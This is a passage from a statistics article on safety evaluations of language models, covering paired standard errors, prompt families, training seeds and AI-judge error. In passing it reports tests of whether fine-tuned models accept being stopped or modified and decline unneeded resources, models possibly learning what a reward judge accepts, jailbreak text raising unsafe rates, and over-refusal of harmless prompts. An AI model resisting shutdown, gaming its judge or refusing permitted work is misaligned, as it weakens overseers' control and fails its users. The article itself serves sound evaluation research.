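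The result for the largest Qwen3 model remains weak whichever version is used. Latif and colleagues made six such comparisons, and correcting for all six would require a p-value below 0.0083.

Fixed effects with unit-level clustering would have been harmless in these comparisons because the usual software adjustment corrects the standard error when there is one completion per prompt.

### When the method cannot matter

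Some differences are so large that any reasonable calculation leads to the same conclusion. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, at different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate fell from 39.0% (170 of 436 answers) for the base model to 3.9% (17 of 436) for the final instruction-tuned version.

Even without the prompt-level results, these two counts put bounds on the paired standard error. If all 17 prompts on which the final version failed were among the base model's 170 failures, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. If none of them were, it would be about 2.6. The unpaired formula gives 2.5. The 35-point fall is at least 13 times any of these figures, and it would be in doubt only if the correct standard error were nearly seven times the 2.6-point maximum.

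Pairing answers by prompt also adds little precision here, because the final version is so rarely unsafe. The base model received the prompts as plain text to continue, while the later versions used a chat format. Some of the drop in unsafe answers may therefore be due to the change in format rather than safety training, and standard errors can't separate the two.

Pairing matters more in the comparison between two finished versions of OLMo 3. The version trained to reason step by step was unsafe on 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, 3.7 points more than the ordinary instruction-following version. The paired analysis gives an interval of 1.15 to 6.19 points and a p-value of 0.009, while an unpaired analysis gives a p-value of about 0.02. Both p-values are below 0.05, but only the paired one comes close to the stricter threshold for six comparisons.

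### What the intervals leave out

Latif and colleagues chose eight completions per prompt after two single-answer runs gave conflicting results. In both runs they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and tested the same saved models with the same recorded settings. In the first run, the GRPO version's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the base model's. In the second, it was 5.5 points lower. ESPG was safer than ES in both runs, by 7.0 points in one and 2.5 in the other.

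At most one response in 100 was identical across the two runs, although greedy decoding should in principle give the same answer every time. The probable cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on which requests the computer processes together. One such difference can change a word, which then changes the rest of the answer. The judge contributed much less to the disagreement. When it graded the saved responses from the second run five times, all five verdicts agreed in 98.7% of cases.

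A single completion per prompt can have at most eight times the variance of an average over eight. In the main test, GRPO's standard error with one completion would therefore be no more than about 2.5 points, compared with 0.9 with eight. The 8.5-point gap between the two greedy runs is large even compared with 2.5 points. Greedy decoding may have added to the gap, because it often sent VibeThinker-3B into repetitive loops. The model reached a final answer on only 64% of the AILuminate prompts in the broader survey, compared with 97% of the time in the main test, which used ordinary random sampling. Wang's advice to average over repeated answers would apply strongly to a model like this.

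The intervals from the main test account for the choice of prompts and the randomness of completions, but not for other sources of error. Latif and colleagues trained each tuned version only once, so the intervals apply to those three models and don't show how reliably each method would work across repeated training runs. They also trained GRPO on a different set of 1,000 prompts, instead of 30, because it had learned nothing from the smaller set. Its poor result therefore isn't a fair basis for comparing it with ESPG.

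The same judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied the training rewards and the test verdicts using nearly the same criteria, so ESPG may have partly learned what this judge accepts. Some evidence against that explanation comes from SORRY-Bench's own judge, a different and much smaller model, which classified ESPG as complying with 19.0% of the original SORRY-Bench requests and the base model with 38.5%. But Latif and colleagues caution that the two figures may come from different settings.

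Latif and colleagues had already used the 200 test prompts to check earlier, shorter training runs, though no model trained on them. When those runs showed no effect, they extended training from about 100 steps to 300. They then used 40 separate prompts to select the version from step 150 of each run. A decision made after seeing test results can favor methods that happen to do well on those prompts, and resampling the same 200 prompts cannot measure how much. Testing on new prompts would be a better check on ESPG's 5.5-point improvement than any change to the standard error.

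## Prompts that come in families

Treating each prompt as one cluster assumes that different prompts are independent. In safety tests they often aren't, because evaluators include the same harmful request in many translations, paraphrases or templates to check that a model refuses it however a user words it. If tuning teaches a model to refuse a request in English, the model will often refuse it in French as well. The two improvements are then partly the same evidence, so the standard error should treat the whole family of prompts as one cluster.

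### The design effect

Suppose each request appears in m versions, and let r be the correlation between the paired differences, D, of two prompts in the same family. The true variance of the average difference is then

1 + (m − 1)r

times the pair-clustered variance. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. It is the same formula that MacKinnon and colleagues give for observations within a cluster, applied one level up.

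In the worked example with 100 prompts, tuning lowered the unsafe rate by 15 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Suppose the 100 prompts were 20 requests, each written in five languages, and that r is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 prompts carry as much information as about 33 unrelated ones. The standard error rises to 2.3 × √3, or 4.0 points, and the 95% interval widens from [−19.5, −10.5] to [−22.8, −7.2].

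The next table gives the false positive rate of a test that should have a rate of 5% but treats every prompt as independent.

| Versions per request (m) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| 10 | 16% | 31% | 47% |
| 60 | 46% | 65% | 76% |

With many versions, even a weak correlation between them raises the false positive rate above the 16.5% that results from the halved variance in the field experiments. The two errors have different causes, and a researcher can make both. In the example, prompt fixed effects with unit-level clustering would halve a variance estimate that was already a third of its correct size, and about 42% of tests would give false positives.

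The relevant correlation is between paired differences, so it can't be taken from Miller's ratios for grouped questions, which are based on scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding assistance, defines r as the share of variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks.

When versions always agree, r is 1 and the design effect equals m. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) came close to this limit in *GYROval* by asking a model each question 30 times with the randomness turned off. They calculated that treating all 30 answers as independent would make standard errors about 5.5 (√30) times too small. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas in which groups of six comparisons share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons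 widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, which implies a design effect between 1.2 and 1.6.

Evaluators can correct the standard error without knowing r. They can average D within each family and apply Miller's paired formula to the averages, if the families are equal in size. They can also resample whole families. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, does this with 1,249 scenarios derived from 152 originals. It compares each model's unsafe rate with and without a safe option available. The rate was higher without one for all 20 models, and none of the 20 intervals for the difference included zero.

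### Two hundred requests in sixty languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026, *How I Aligned Your Model*) built a much larger set of families to train and test models in many languages. They replaced the harmful details in an English request with blanks, translated the template, added two paraphrases in each language, and filled the blanks in about five ways. One request can therefore yield 15 harmful prompts per language. They turned 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, into a test of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including some harmless controls. They also turned 500 requests from a second collection, WildGuardMix, into 307,565 translated harmful prompts in 44 languages, or about 600 per request.

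Answers to different versions of the same template are clearly correlated. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model gave unsafe answers to every version of 5.8% of the WildGuardMix templates, compared with the 0.14% expected if the answers were independent.

Neuwinger and colleagues then tuned several open models on refusals and helpful answers, keeping every version of the test requests out of the training data. In a further stage, they trained the models to prefer good answers over bad ones. The table shows average unsafe rates on HarmBench across the 60 languages, with 95% intervals.

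| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After the further stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% (8.6 to 12.3) | 3.0% (2.4 to 3.8) | 1.4% (1.0 to 1.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% (13.8 to 18.1) | 1.7% (1.3 to 2.1) | 2.0% (1.6 to 2.4) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% (19.5 to 23.5) | 4.3% (3.7 to 5.0) | 2.9% (2.3 to 3.5) |

These intervals come from resampling whole requests 2,000 times, keeping every version of each request together. In the tests of released models, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the translated WildGuardMix prompts, with an interval from 9.4% to 12.1%. That implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, roughly 12 times what the pooled formula gives for 300,000 independent prompts. The result is about as precise as one from 2,000 unrelated prompts, so the translations added some information beyond the 500 requests, but far less than the same number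 of independent prompts would have.

The table gives an interval for each version of a model but none for the change that tuning produced. The missing interval hardly matters for the large drops. Olmo's rate, for example, fell by 17.2 points, and the standard error of that change can't exceed about 1.4 points, the sum of the two versions' standard errors. The missing interval does matter for Llama's rise from 1.7% to 2.0% in the further stage. The two versions' intervals overlap, but the rise would be significant if their rates had a correlation above roughly 0.7 across requests, which is plausible for such closely related models.

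Some of the study's other comparisons use a different unit. Neuwinger and colleagues asked whether prompts with local details, such as a country's own organizations and events, drew more unsafe answers than plain translations. They calculated one difference per language and tested whether the 58 differences on HarmBench tended to go the same way. But all 58 come from the same 200 requests, so the test is informative about other languages and not about other requests. If local details happened to make a few of those requests more effective, that could increase the difference in many languages at once, and the test would count each language as separate evidence.

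For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, local details raised the unsafe rate on HarmBench by 2.25 points (interval 1.28 to 3.24) and lowered it on WildGuardMix by 1.86 points (interval 1.03 to 2.59). Both p-values were below 0.001. The reversal may be real, since the two collections contain different kinds of requests, but it shows how much the result can depend on the choice of requests.

The intervals from resampling requests suggest that the HarmBench result is weaker than it looks. They imply standard errors of about 0.9 points for the translated prompts and 2.1 for the localized ones. Even if the two rates were perfectly correlated across requests, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 in the test by language, and an increase of 2.25 points would fall just short of significance.

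Another test compared paraphrases with the main translation, counting every combination of language and request as a separate trial, so up to 44 trials share one request. The test is also flawed because each trial compares two paraphrased templates with one main template. When unsafe answers are rare, a lone failure is twice as likely to come from a paraphrase, so about two thirds of the trials that differ would show more failures among the paraphrases even if wording had no effect. For Qwen3.5-27B, which almost never failed, the split was 280 to 116, not far from two to one.

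One experiment in the study does resample requests and keep the comparison paired. It used one language for each of 200 families and measured how the unsafe rate changed when standard jailbreak text surrounded the request. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose by 11.2 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 15.0. The same calculation would have given intervals for the effect of tuning.

### Thirty questions in six wordings

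*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, studies the reverse of safety tuning. Kaplan trained two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, and measured whether the models behaved worse on other subjects.

Two of the tests have 30 questions each, and each question comes in six paraphrases. One measures whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require, and the other measures whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third test has 35 single harmful requests from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt twice. Kaplan paired the answers of two models prompt by prompt and resampled whole questions 10,000 times.

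To check the method, Kaplan compared each model's first set of answers with its second, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 models and settings, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero twice in the test about resources, once in the test about being stopped, and never for the harmful requests. Two in 40 is the expected 5%, but with so few comparisons, that result is also compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

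As with the pooled method, comparing a model with itself is too easy a test. The differences are pure sampling noise, so r is zero and a method that ignored the families would pass too. The families start to matter when training changes a model more on some questions than on others, as the measured design effects show:

| Model and share of harmful training answers | Change in acceptable answers (points) | Design effect |
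|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, 75% | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, 100% | −12.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 75% | −18.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, 75% | −30.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100% | −30.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, 100% | −42.9 | 3.0 |

These figures come from the test about resources, and each change is relative to the same model trained only on correct answers. The design effect grows steadily with the size of the change. With 12 pairs of answers per question, a design effect of 3.0 corresponds to an r of about 0.18. Safety tuning with a strong but uneven effect would probably produce the same pattern, so an r measured on a mild intervention may be too low for a stronger one.

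Kaplan also reports how large a change each test would detect 80% of the time. For the test about resources, this ranged from about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, which nearly always answered acceptably, to about 11 points for Llama. The test with 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Detecting a 5-point change in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. Differences in rare behavior are even harder to detect. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and answers to the same few questions aren't independent.

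### Planning for enough requests

Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between more requests and more versions of each request. To measure how this choice affects precision, Qiu drew sets of 100 math problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much one model's score varied between draws.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
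|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The correlation within templates was 0.74, so extra problems from the same template added almost no precision. Qiu calculates that going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. Similarly, the 20 requests in five languages from the worked example gave a standard error of 4.0 points. Translating them into five more languages would reduce it to 3.8 points if r stayed at 0.5. Adding 20 new requests in the original five languages would add the same number of prompts but reduce it to 2.8 points.

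Resampling families works poorly when there are few of them, for the same reason that pair clustering becomes unreliable below about 20 pairs. In Qiu's tests on software tasks, intervals from resampling code repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository leaves nothing to resample.

Even 20 families can be too few for a clear answer. Burnat and Davidson tested whether the framing of a prompt affected harmful answers differently in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The usual large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled their 20 tasks gave 0.18. The estimate kept the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, but harmful answers were so rare that some resamples contained hardly any, which made the standard errors unstable. They chose 0.025 as their main result. The result is more safely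 called suggestive, because large-sample tests tend to give p-values that are too small with so few families.

Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test or a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The evaluator then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated math tests, and to 94% or 95% on the software tasks, even with a single repository. But coverage was as low as 76% for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

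These results are for one model's score. A pilot for a safety comparison would have to estimate the correlation of paired differences, ideally using an earlier base model and a tuned version that changed by a similar amount. Qiu also warns that differences between subjects or difficulty levels can be mistaken for similarity within prompt families. If a safety test always includes the same number of requests about fraud and about weapons, evaluators should estimate r within those categories.

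As with single prompts, the intervals don't cover kinds of requests that a test leaves out. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models recognize AI-written scams, resamples whole scenario families (20 in all) but cautions that the resulting intervals don't guarantee similar results in real use.

If a tuned model never fails, its results contain no variation from which to estimate a correlation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without an unsafe answer are enough to rule out an unsafe rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level, provided the prompts are approximately independent. If they were 30 requests in about ten versions each, and all versions of a request always got the same result, a model with a 1% unsafe rate would pass the test 74% of the time.

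## Repeated runs, training seeds and judges

Some published intervals are narrow because the researchers repeated only part of the experiment. They might rerun the same prompts, or retrain the model and test it on the same prompts, and calculate an interval from the variation in the results. Such an interval can be correct for that kind of repetition but too narrow to cover what would happen with new prompts or a different judge. The halved variance is a different problem because it matches no kind of repetition except by coincidence.

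### Five runs on the same 100 prompts

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, tried to improve the safety instruction that a developer places before a user's message. They compared instructions on one model, Google's small Gemma 3 1B, but the statistics are the same as for two models because they tested each instruction on the same prompts. The original instruction was one sentence telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The new ones came from an optimization method that strengthened the instruction's influence on harmful requests and weakened it on harmless ones.

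The test had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Dherin and colleagues ran the whole test five times with each instruction, which gave five completions per prompt. For each run, they subtracted the original instruction's unsafe rate from the new one's. With R runs, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s among the R differences, their 95% interval is

d̄ ± t × s/√R

For five runs, t is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of s. The best-performing new instruction lowered the unsafe rate by 3.86 points, with an interval from 0.99 to 6.73, which implies a standard error of about 1.03 points.

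All five runs used the same prompts. If the new instruction works unusually well on one of them, it improves the result by about the same amount in every run and adds nothing to s. The spread between runs therefore reflects only the randomness of the completions, and the standard error calculated from it applies only to these 100 prompts. It supports the claim that the new instruction would probably win again if someone reran them. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals test robustness to randomness in the completions "rather than to the choice of prompts".

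To generalize to new prompts, Dherin and colleagues rely on having kept the test prompts out of both the optimization and the selection of candidates. This protects against overfitting, but 100 unseen prompts are still only a sample. When they randomly split their pool of 300 harmful prompts into three sets of 100, the original instruction's unsafe rate differed between sets by up to 5.2 points. The rate of refusing harmless prompts differed by up to 8.0 points. They therefore rearranged the sets to match in difficulty, which also made the test set more like the selection set than a fresh sample would be.

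Those gaps are for single rates, and a paired difference should vary less. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much less. Under the original instruction, 75 of the 100 harmful test prompts never drew an unsafe completion in the trials that Dherin and colleagues used to sort prompts by difficulty. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from the other 25. The standard error for new prompts would be about 1.2 points if the improvement were spread evenly over those 25, and about 2.2 points if it came from four prompts that went from always unsafe to always safe. In the second case, the interval would include zero.

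In the more favorable case, the interval for new prompts would run from about −6.3 to −1.4, slightly narrower than the published one, because a calculation based on 100 prompts uses a multiplier of about 2 instead of 2.776. The estimate of s is also unstable with so few runs. For 32 instructions of another type, all tested with five runs on the same prompts, the margin of error for the change in the unsafe rate ranged from 1.3 to 8.8 points. Evaluators who care only about a fixed list of prompts can get a steadier figure from the variation within each prompt, as in the invented example.

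The 3.86-point improvement was also the strongest of 11 candidates on the test set, so it is probably somewhat too high. Results on other collections were mixed. On AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, all 11 candidates lowered the unsafe rate, but only one did so significantly. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, all 11 increased the rate of refusing harmless prompts by at least 5.56 points, whereas the best candidate had lowered that rate by 4.04 points on the original test set (interval −6.98 to −1.10). Clustering by prompt wouldn't have revealed this reversal either, because it covers only new prompts of the same kind.

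### One model or a training method

Papers often report an average over several "seeds", which can mean sampling seeds or training seeds. A sampling seed determines which completions a finished model produces. Larsen varied sampling seeds and found that 12% to 24% of prompts changed between refusal and compliance at a temperature of 1, depending on the model. Even at a temperature of 0, 5% to 12% did. A training seed affects the model itself, for example by changing the order of the training examples. Retraining with several training seeds shows how much a method's results vary between training runs.

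Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained Google's Gemma-4-12B-it on 465 pairs of responses, each with one labeled as better. They repeated the training with five seeds and compared the results with the original model. The test had 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts. The models answered each prompt once, without random sampling. They counted refusals by searching the start of each response for phrases such as "I cannot".

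The untrained model refused 45.19% of the harmless prompts. The five trained models refused 40.71%, 40.49%, 40.71%, 40.86% and 41.32%, an average reduction of 4.37 points. The standard deviation of the five rates is 0.31 points, so the same t formula gives a narrow interval for the average change, from −4.75 to −3.98 points. This interval holds the untrained model's rate constant and estimates the average change if Lyu and Rahmani trained many more models on the same data and tested them on the same prompts.

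They also calculated a second interval that allows for new prompts. It starts from a table with a row for each of the S seeds and a column for each of the P prompts. Each cell is 1 if only the trained model refused the prompt, −1 if only the untrained model did, and 0 if they agreed. The variance of the table's average is

σ²(seeds)/S + σ²(prompts)/P + σ²(rest)/(SP)

The first term covers differences between seeds that affect all prompts, the second covers differences between prompts that affect all seeds, and the third covers everything else, such as one seed's unusual response to one prompt. The seed-only interval omits only the second term. If the estimated variance between seeds is zero, the formula is the same as pair-level clustering applied to each prompt's average over the five seeds.

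| Comparison | Difference in refusals (points) | Seeds only | Seeds and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained minus untrained, harmless prompts | −4.37 | −4.75 to −3.98 | −5.46 to −3.28 |
| Trained minus untrained, toxic prompts | −1.13 | −1.35 to −0.91 | −2.00 to −0.26 |
| Trained on older labels minus untrained, harmless prompts | −1.38 | −2.18 to −0.58 | −2.23 to −0.53 |
| The same with 443 pairs instead of 465 | −0.58 | −1.00 to −0.15 | −1.16 to 0.01 |
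| Older labels minus labels from an AI judge, 443 pairs, toxic prompts | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | −0.42 to 1.03 |

In the first row, allowing for new prompts makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. The standard error grows about fourfold, but the multiplier falls from 2.776 to about 1.96. Roughly 94% of the variance in that row comes from the choice of prompts. In the third row, the two intervals are almost equally wide, because one of the five seeds produced a model that refused noticeably less than the others. Researchers therefore can't assume in advance that the variation from either prompts or seeds is negligible.

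Lyu and Rahmani calculated 18 differences in this way. Fourteen of the seed-only intervals excluded zero, but only twelve still did after allowing for new prompts. The two that changed are in the last two rows of the table.

Which interval is right depends on the claim:

| Claim | What has to vary in the calculation |
|---|---|
| This model is safer on these prompts | Completions |
| This model is safer on prompts of this kind | Completions and prompts |
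| This training method makes models safer on these prompts | Completions and training seeds |
| This training method makes models safer on prompts of this kind | Completions, prompts and training seeds |

A developer deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint (one saved version of a model) needs the second row. Other training runs don't matter, because users will only talk to this model. A researcher recommending a training method to others needs the fourth row, and a single training run isn't enough for that, however many prompts the test contains. Someone planning to use the method once needs an even wider interval, because one new model will vary more than an average of five. Based on the five rates above, the next model trained in the same way should refuse between about 39.9% and 41.8% of the same harmless prompts.

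Seeds made little difference in most of Lyu and Rahmani's results, but other studies found more variation. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the share of successful attacks had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three training seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes and found differences of up to 2.3 points in the unsafe rate and 8.0 points in refusals of harmless prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a small Llama model trained on the same data could have a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of this variation comes from the completions rather than the training.

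Variation of this size would matter in the VibeThinker-3B study, which trained each method once. ESPG was 3.81 points safer than ES, with a standard error of about 1.15 points for new prompts. If each method's unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across training seeds, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from seeds alone. The result would still be good evidence that the ESPG checkpoint is safer than the ES checkpoint, but only weak evidence that ESPG is the better method.

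### The choice of judge

Dherin and colleagues had their AI judge mark every response five times and took the majority verdict. All five verdicts agreed in 99.79% of cases. This shows that the judge is consistent, but another judge could be equally consistent and give different verdicts.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much such choices matter. He uses the term "total evaluation error" for the combined uncertainty from test items, judges, the wording of the judge's instructions, sampling settings and repeated runs. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that include all these sources. If the larger standard errors are right, a nominal 95% interval based on the usual ones contains the true value only about 44% to 64% of the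 time. For comparison, halving the variance makes the standard error 29% smaller.

The safety application used 36 prompts from AILuminate, each answered by four models. After Messing dropped three of the responses, 141 items remained, each consisting of a prompt and one model's response. Three AI judges marked them under several wordings of the instructions, and they rated 94% of the items safe. The variance of the overall safe rate divides as follows:

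| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges differ in overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Items differ within hazard categories | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

The three sources that involve judges make up 73% of the total, and between 68% and 83% when any one judge is left out. Repeating the same judge's verdict addresses a source that contributed less than 0.5%.

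More prompts don't solve the problem. With N items and M judges, and leaving out the smaller terms, the variance is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(items × judges)/(NM)

The middle term doesn't depend on N, so with a single judge the usual confidence interval keeps shrinking as N grows, even though the estimate partly reflects how strict that judge is. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would nearly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. A full design with eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

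The wider intervals account for how the safe rate might have differed if the evaluators had chosen other judges. They are too wide for someone who cares only about this panel's verdicts, and in Messing's simulations they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time. He also estimated the differences in strictness from only three judges, so the 43.8% is uncertain. He treated the 141 items as separate, although up to four of them share a prompt.

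### What cancels when one judge marks both models

Messing's figures are for a single rate, so they can't be used to correct the standard error of a difference between two rates. A judge that is strict with both models raises both unsafe rates, and much of that increase cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share f of safe answers and misses a share m of unsafe ones. If the base model's true unsafe rate is p̄, the judge will report a rate of

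(1 − m) × p̄ + f × (1 − p̄)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers. If f and m are the same for the tuned model, whose true rate is q̄, subtracting the two reported rates gives

(1 − f − m) × (q̄ − p̄)

So the judge's general strictness cancels, but the measured difference between the models is still smaller than the true one. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates applied to both models, the measured difference would be less than half the true one. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference system, partly to absorb errors common to both.

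The next table uses the true unsafe rates from the invented example, 30% for the base model and 15% for the tuned one.

| Judge's errors | Base model, as judged | Tuned model, as judged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | −15 |
| Misses 10% of unsafe answers and flags 10% of safe ones, for both models | 34% | 22% | −12 |
| Misses 16.4% and flags 37.9%, for both models | 51.6% | 44.8% | −6.9 |
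| Misses 10% for both, but flags 20% of the base model's safe answers and 10% of the tuned model's | 41% | 22% | −19 |

If a judge has the same error rates for both models, its errors make real differences harder to detect but don't create false ones. When the two models are equally unsafe, their judged rates are also equal on average, and a test based on pair-level clustering still gives 5% false positives.

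If a judge's error rates differ between two models, their judged unsafe rates can differ even when their true rates are equal. Suppose both models are unsafe 20% of the time, and the judge catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 10% of the base model's safe answers and 5% of the tuned model's. The judged rates are 28% and 24%, so the tuned model looks 4 points safer. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 2.3 points, this difference would often not be statistically significant. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the difference would nearly always be significant.

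*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule that the error in a measured difference between two models equals the judge's net error on one model's answers minus its net error on the other's. Net error is the share of all answers wrongly flagged minus the share wrongly passed. The pair-clustered standard error already includes the judge's mistakes on individual answers, because they make the difference between models vary from prompt to prompt. It can't include a tendency to favor one model, because that shifts the average difference itself. Messing's breakdown doesn't measure this tendency either, since it has no term for interactions between the judge and the model being judged.

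Safety tuning is likely to cause unequal errors because it changes how a model writes as well as whether it helps. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer can sway AI safety judges. It tested apologies, among other features, because they often accompany refusals. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting responses as stories without changing their meaning made several safety judges miss more of the unsafe ones. The risk is greater when the judge also supplied the training rewards, as in the VibeThinker-3B study. Lyu and Rahmani's phrase search has a similar weakness, since training could change how a model words its refusals.

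One judge can also be much more accurate for one model than for another. Fiedler measured accuracy as 1 − f − m, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B marked answers to biology questions, its accuracy was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for Gemma 3. On mathematics questions it was about equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this happens partly because judges share some mistakes with models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and so overrate them. But Mistral Large, a judge from another company, also did much worse on Gemma 3's biology answers than on Qwen 2.5's. These tests have correct answers, so the gaps could be larger or smaller when judges assess safety.

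Crayton tested whether such errors cancel in practice, comparing follow-up prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer marked whether they made unsupported claims. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's marks showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral prompt. A separate AI rater's marks put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher than the rater's (interval 1.3 to 12.8). In another comparison on the same cases, the errors cancelled almost completely, and the two estimates differed by only 0.3 points. The separate rater was also a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two automatic methods, not error against the truth.

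This was hard to see from the scorer's overall accuracy. In a different sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the rater 92% of the time, yet the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt types. With so few responses of each type, a test couldn't rule out that the true rates were equal. Crayton estimates that it would take about 292 acceptable answers of each type to detect a difference between wrongly flagging 20% and 30% of them.

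Evaluators can estimate f and m from a sample of answers that people have labeled, and correct the judged rate by subtracting f and dividing by 1 − f − m. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for a single rate and includes the uncertainty of the labeled sample in the interval. Fiedler warns against comparing two models by correcting both rates with labels from only one model's answers. In one of his tests, a shared correction reversed the sign of a real difference and gave an interval that made the wrong sign look certain.

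Separate corrections avoid that mistake but need many labels. Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 labeled responses per prompt type and got an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points. When the rater marked all 300 matched cases directly, the interval was 2.1 to 11.8 points. For a safety comparison, the equivalent would be to have people label both models' answers to the same prompts and calculate the paired difference from those labels.

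## How developers and evaluators report safety rates

The studies examined so far are research papers that explain their calculations, but most claims about the safety of widely used models come from system cards, the reports developers publish when they release a model. A system card usually compares the new model with its predecessors rather than the base model it was tuned from. The statistical problem is the same if all the models answered the same prompts.

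Five documents give some idea of current practice. The most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards. Another is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, whose executive summary compares that model with earlier ones in words. The others are Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), an evaluation of Opus 5.5 by the independent AI testing organization METR (2026), and *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of an OpenAI system card. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz also reviews the new model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

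| Document | Test | Number of prompts | Interval for each model | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 card | Single harmful requests | Not given with the results | Yes, method not stated | No |
| Fable 5.1 card | Election requests | 300 harmful, 300 harmless | Yes, method not stated | No |
| Fable 5.1 card | Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Not given with the results | Yes, method not stated | No |
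| Fable 5.1 card | Questions that test for social stereotypes | Not given with the results | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 card, executive summary | Comparisons in words | None given | A "margin of error" without a number | No |
| Opus 4.1 card | Single harmful requests in English | Not given in the table of results | Yes, for each thinking mode | No |
| GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz | One test with percentage scores | Not quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
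| METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 | No safety rates | – | – | – |

None of these safety figures comes with an interval for the difference between two models. Variance can be halved only in the standard error of a difference, so the published figures don't have the bias found in the field experiments. Readers have to work out the uncertainty of the difference themselves, usually without the information they need.

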